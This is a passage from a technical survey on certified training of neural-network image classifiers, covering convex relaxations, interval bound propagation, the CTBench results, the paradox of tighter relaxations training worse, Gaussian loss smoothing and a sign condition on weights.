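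The current version still states that P1 is exact if the reachable set is a convex polytope after every layer. This condition is not necessary, as the chain of maxima with linked inputs shows.

The earlier version, *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations*, already claims completeness only if we may rewrite the network or split the input region, and shows that the error can otherwise be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues published the paper under its present title at ICLR 2026. Its abstract states the negative result first and calls multi-neuron relaxations "inherently incomplete".

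Mao and colleagues also state that they have formalised all the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This is a useful safeguard for a paper whose early version relied on a false lemma, since Lean wouldn't have accepted the faulty step. Lean doesn't check that the formal definitions of P1 and Pr match those in the text, so readers still have to compare them. The formal theorem must also state explicitly that the input region contains more than one point, because it is false without this condition.

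## Training networks that can be verified

Every relaxation short of the full hull is inexact for some networks, but training can steer a network away from these. Certified training does this by including a relaxation in the training loss. For each training image, it bounds how far each wrong class's score could rise above the correct one's within the box of permitted changes. It puts these bounds into the usual loss function and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

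Networks trained for verification are much easier to verify than ordinary ones, but they also misclassify many more images. This may be because few good classifiers have a form that the relaxation bounds well. Other possible causes are that gradient descent works poorly with tight bounds, or that interval bounds force the weights into a restrictive pattern.

### How large the gap is

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark published at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, compared six certified training methods under the same conditions. They tuned each method afresh and used the same convolutional network throughout, with seven layers and more than 10 million weights. They report three percentages:

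- Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share for which an attack also finds no misclassified image in the box.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that there is none.

The true share of robustly classified images lies between the last two. The verifier, MN-BaB, combines multi-neuron constraints with case splitting. It is complete given unlimited time, but here it had 1,000 seconds per image.

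The table gives the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to ε.

| Dataset and ε | Natural, ordinary training | Best certified method | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | TAPS | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
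| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | TAPS | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is 56 points below the ordinary network's natural accuracy. About 37 of these points come from mistakes on unchanged images and another 18 from successful attacks. The verifier leaves 0.6 points undecided. At 2/255, the corresponding figures are 12, 11 and 3 points. Loose bounds at verification time therefore explain little of the gap. If relaxations cause the rest, they must do so through their effect on training.

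Part of the gap comes from making the network robust rather than from making its robustness provable. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a network trained on PGD attacks, without any relaxation, had a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. But the verifier did not prove robustness on any of the first ten test images within the time limit, so Mao and colleagues put the network's certified accuracy at about zero.

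The best methods don't minimise a sound bound. MTL-IBP uses the loss

(1 − τ)·(loss on the attack's image) + τ·(loss from interval bounds).

The attack may miss the worst image, so the attack term can be too low, while the interval term is usually too high. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest. Training can use these inexact estimates because the verifier produces the proof afterward.

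The best weight τ on the interval bounds was 0.01 for boxes of radius 2/255 and 0.5 for boxes of radius 8/255. Training with interval bounds alone gave a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255, more than 8 points below MTL-IBP. At 8/255 it gave 35.28%, which was 0.13 points below MTL-IBP.

### Expressivity and network size

Baader and colleagues start from this gap and ask whether convex relaxations impose a fundamental limit. They hypothesize that training with a tighter relaxation lets a network of the same architecture learn more functions. They also conclude that researchers should study multi-neuron and non-convex methods, because the triangle relaxation fails on max(x, y).

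Expressivity can't explain the gap if networks may be arbitrarily large. Suppose an accurate classifier keeps its scores a fixed margin apart throughout the boxes around the test images. By the approximation theorem for interval bounds, there is then an accurate network that can be verified on these boxes with interval bounds. Verification only requires bounds tight enough to prove the signs of the score differences, so it doesn't matter that no network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds.

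But the networks in the benchmark have a fixed size. The number of neurons in the approximation theorem's construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. We can't conclude from the theorems whether 10 million weights are enough for an accurate classifier with good interval bounds.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) doubled the width of the standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 55.85% to 56.18% with interval training, and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR, which computes interval bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example. At 8/255, certified accuracy with interval training fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. These small changes are some indirect evidence that network size is not the main limit, although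 even the doubled network may be far too small.

They also varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that interval bounds certify. The share peaked at 7 layers and then fell. This suggests a problem with training, since limited expressivity is unlikely to explain the fall. An extra affine layer and ReLU layer can copy the outputs of the ReLU layer before them, because these are never negative, and the copying doesn't loosen the interval bounds, so a deeper network can do everything a shallower one can if the added layers are wide enough.

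### Tighter bounds that train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with a tighter relaxation can give a worse network, even though it overstates the worst case less. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five relaxations and verified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure a relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certifies on an ordinarily trained network against the size of the box, and computed the area under the curve.

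| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The relaxation hBox uses interval bounds for unstable neurons but treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly. DeepZ bounds each unstable neuron between two parallel lines with the slope of the chord. CROWN-IBP (R) uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

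The comparison between hBox and interval bounds is the most informative because hBox is never looser on any network. With the weights from interval training, hBox would therefore certify at least the same 86.8% of images. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so expressivity can't explain the lower result, since better weights existed and training didn't find them. Jovanović and colleagues state a general theorem that if we could always find the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation would certify at least as many images.

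The failure has been traced to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. One is discontinuity. Consider the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 on [−1, 1], where w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the network's true minimum is 1. CROWN chooses the lower line of each unstable neuron based on the limits of the neuron's input, which here are l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. If w ≤ 0, it uses the line 0 and gets the exact lower bound 1. If w > 0, it uses the neuron's input x + w and gets the lower bound w, so the bound drops from 1 to near 0 as w rises past 0.

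The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past 0, then rises back to 1 at w = 1. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and reducing w to 0 would raise it to 1. But the gradient gives only the slope at the current point, so a method that follows it increases w instead.

The hBox lower bound can jump as a weight changes, even for a network that always outputs zero, such as ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w). On [−1, 1], the bound is −(1 + w) for w between −1 and 1, because both neurons are unstable and hBox treats them as independent. The bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1, where the neurons become stable and the two terms cancel. The interval bound instead stays at −2 for all larger w, which is looser but easier for gradient descent because there is no jump.

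The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights by an amount t along a fixed direction, interval bounds and hBox are piecewise-linear in t. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by the chord's slope u/(u − l), where l and u both depend on t, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. Adding many such ratios with different denominators raises the degree quickly. Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Actual degrees may be much lower, but in their measurements, gradient descent with DeepZ got stuck at poor local optima.

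Changes to the relaxations that removed one problem usually introduced another or made the bounds looser, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed interval bounds.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, removing them should make tight relaxations useful for training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this. They replace the loss L(θ) at the weights θ by its average over random changes to the weights:

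L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

This average is provably infinitely differentiable, even if L has jumps, as long as L doesn't grow too fast. On a small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum of the DeepPoly loss in place, σ = 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and σ = 5·10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

The smoothed loss is an average that we can't compute exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, changes the weights by e and by −e, compares the two losses, and repeats this for many random choices of e. It needs only the value of the loss. RGS averages ordinary gradients at a few slightly changed copies of the network. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but ordinary gradients ignore the jumps in the loss, so their average need not be the gradient of the smoothed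 loss.

With PGPE and 256 loss evaluations per step, they trained networks of about 5,000 to 7,000 weights and verified all of them with MN-BaB. The table gives certified accuracy:

| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
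| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beats interval bounds in every row, so smoothing does reverse their order. DeepPoly with PGPE also beats ordinary interval training at the two small values of ε, but not at the two large ones. At 8/255, smoothing made DeepPoly slightly worse.

RGS made larger networks feasible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights had these certified accuracies:

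- 45.36% with interval training
- 53.16% with DeepPoly and ordinary gradients
- 53.81% with MTL-IBP
- 54.91% with DeepPoly and RGS

Most of the gain over interval training here came without any smoothing, so the paradox is not universal. Jovanović and colleagues focused on ε = 0.3 and 8/255, where the boxes are large.

A wider network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% with DeepPoly and RGS. With 17.2 million weights, interval training reached 55.99% and MTL-IBP reached 64.41%. DeepPoly requires too much computation to train the largest network, so we don't know whether its advantage would persist at that size.

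At 8/255, the five-layer network reached 25.25% when trained with DeepPoly and RGS from a standard start, compared with 29.12% for interval training. Starting from the interval-trained weights raised the DeepPoly and RGS result to 29.25%, so this training still depends heavily on where it begins. Balauca and colleagues think that large boxes require a stronger restriction on the weights than DeepPoly provides.

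### Interval bounds and the signs of the weights

Interval bounds are easy to train with, but they restrict the weights. Mao and colleagues (2023) show this restriction for networks without ReLU layers, where we can write down both the exact and the interval bounds.

Take two layers with weight matrices A and B, so that the network computes BAx, and an input box with half-widths r. The exact half-widths of the output are |BA|r, while interval bounds give |B||A|r. For input j and output i, the first formula uses the absolute value of the sum of BᵢₖAₖⱼ over all hidden neurons k, and the second uses the sum of the absolute values. The two agree for every box exactly when the following condition holds:

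**Sign condition.** For each input j and output i, the products BᵢₖAₖⱼ are either all at least 0 or all at most 0.

Each product is the contribution of one path from an input to an output, so the condition requires all paths between the same input and output to have contributions of the same sign.

The simplest violation of the sign condition is x − x on [−1, 1]. The first layer copies x into two values and the second subtracts one from the other, so the products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1. The output is always 0, but interval bounds return [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. For x + x, they also return [−2, 2], which is exact. The sign condition doesn't apply to DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, because they treat affine layers exactly.

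The sign condition also limits which functions a network can compute with exact interval bounds. Suppose the two outputs are x + y and x − y. A hidden neuron with nonzero input weights a₁ and a₂ and nonzero output weights b₁ and b₂ contributes the four products b₁a₁, b₁a₂, b₂a₁ and b₂a₂. The sign condition requires each of these to have the same sign as the corresponding coefficient in the outputs. Multiplied together, the four contributions give (a₁a₂b₁b₂)², which is positive, but the coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their product is negative. So no hidden neuron can connect both inputs to both outputs.

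If no weight or coefficient is zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely in a network with d inputs and d outputs, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Zero weights can avoid this restriction, for example by copying x and y separately and combining them only at the end, but then each hidden neuron contributes less.

To measure how close a network comes to the condition, Mao and colleagues divide the exact half-width of the output range by the half-width that interval bounds give. This ratio, called the tightness, is 1 if the bounds are exact. With random initial weights, it is small and shrinks as networks get wider and deeper. For ReLU networks, they measure it on boxes so small that no neuron switches between active and inactive. The next table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

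| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Interval bounds | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

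COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies of both methods come from earlier papers, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so nearly exact interval bounds are unnecessary if the verifier is much stronger than interval bounds. At 8/255, the two networks with a tightness above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy.

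Changing the tightness within a single method gives similar results. When Mao and colleagues shrank SABR's box at 2/255, the tightness fell, and both natural and certified accuracy rose until the tightness dropped below 0.5. Among the CTBench networks for CIFAR-10, those with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy at 2/255, but Mao and colleagues found no clear relationship at 8/255.

### Weighing the explanations

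At small ε, the sign restriction explains much of the accuracy that interval training loses. Methods that relax it, such as MTL-IBP with τ = 0.01, gain more than 8 points of certified accuracy and more than 11 points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. The restriction doesn't explain why tighter relaxations, which don't impose it, did worse on MNIST. Optimisation is the likelier cause there, since hBox would have done better with the weights that interval training found.

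At large ε, neither account is enough. Smoothing doesn't help, and the six methods in the CTBench runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ by less than 3 points of certified accuracy. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large boxes make many more neurons unstable, so that verification becomes too slow unless training suppresses these neurons. If so, part of the gap depends on the verifier's time limit.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images had a label that could not be proved for any of the six CTBench networks. If the failures were independent, we would expect about zero such images. The best network failed on 605, so about three quarters of its failures are common to all six. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that some images are intrinsically hard, but all six methods use interval bounds in training, so a shared weakness of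 these bounds could produce the same overlap.

Limited expressivity at a fixed size could still be a problem. The experiments don't separate it from poor training, because a network that fails to reach high certified accuracy may be too small or badly trained. Even a guarantee that a good network exists would not make it easy to find, because converting a given network into one with good interval bounds is NP-hard in the worst case.

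### What the proofs suggest for network design

The proofs show which ways of encoding a function lead to loose bounds from convex relaxations. They suggest four design rules, which are speculative because the experiments above compare training methods, not alternative encodings.

Interval bounds lose precision whenever paths with opposite signs connect the same input and output. Tighter relaxations lose less, but they still can't bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) exactly when the neurons are unstable. However, the networks with a tightness near 1 have the lowest natural accuracy, so the aim should be to avoid only the cancellation that the function doesn't need.

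Some image networks limit each neuron's output to the range from 0 to 6. This is a scaled version of the clamp, so interval analysis gives exact bounds on every box for the nested form 6 − ReLU(6 − ReLU(x)), but not for the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6). A verifier can also relax the clamp directly as a single monotone function, and then the choice of encoding doesn't matter.

It helps to treat a maximum as a unit of its own, because if we rewrite max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y), the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds on every box. Sometimes we can avoid the maximum altogether by bounding each score difference separately. Suppose the correct class always scores 1.2 and two other classes score x and y, each between 0 and 1. The margin 1.2 − max(x, y) is at least 0.2, but the triangle relaxation of the rewritten maximum gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is too low to prove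 that the correct class wins. If we bound 1.2 − x and 1.2 − y separately, we find that both are at least 0.2, so the correct class always wins.

M1 bounds y + ReLU(x − y) exactly on the unit square because it relates the unstable neuron to the stable one that outputs y, while k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons. This difference could matter for networks from certified training, which have very few unstable neurons. In the CTBench networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of unstable neurons is 1% to 1.5% based on sampling and at most 3.4% based on interval bounds. A relaxation that groups only these neurons leaves out more than 96% of the network. Computing the full hull over all inputs of a layer takes too much computation for these networks, so a practical method would have to select a few stable neurons, such as those that the next layer adds to the unstable one.

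Training with multi-neuron relaxations would use the theory more directly. In the paper that defines P1, Mao and colleagues prove that adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons to a network can make a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation exact. Such relaxations therefore avoid the limit that the triangle relaxation has for max(x, y), and Mao and colleagues propose developing methods to train with them.

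PGPE could be a starting point, because it needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient. Balauca and colleagues point out that it would work with multi-neuron constraints, but they didn't try this. The closest method they tried was α-CROWN, which improves DeepPoly's lower slopes separately for each problem. On a network with 1,100 weights, it raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 85.00% to 85.15%. The amount of compute needed is a serious obstacle. Even with plain DeepPoly, PGPE took 304 GPU-hours to train a network of about 5,000 weights, and multi-neuron constraints take more compute to solve.
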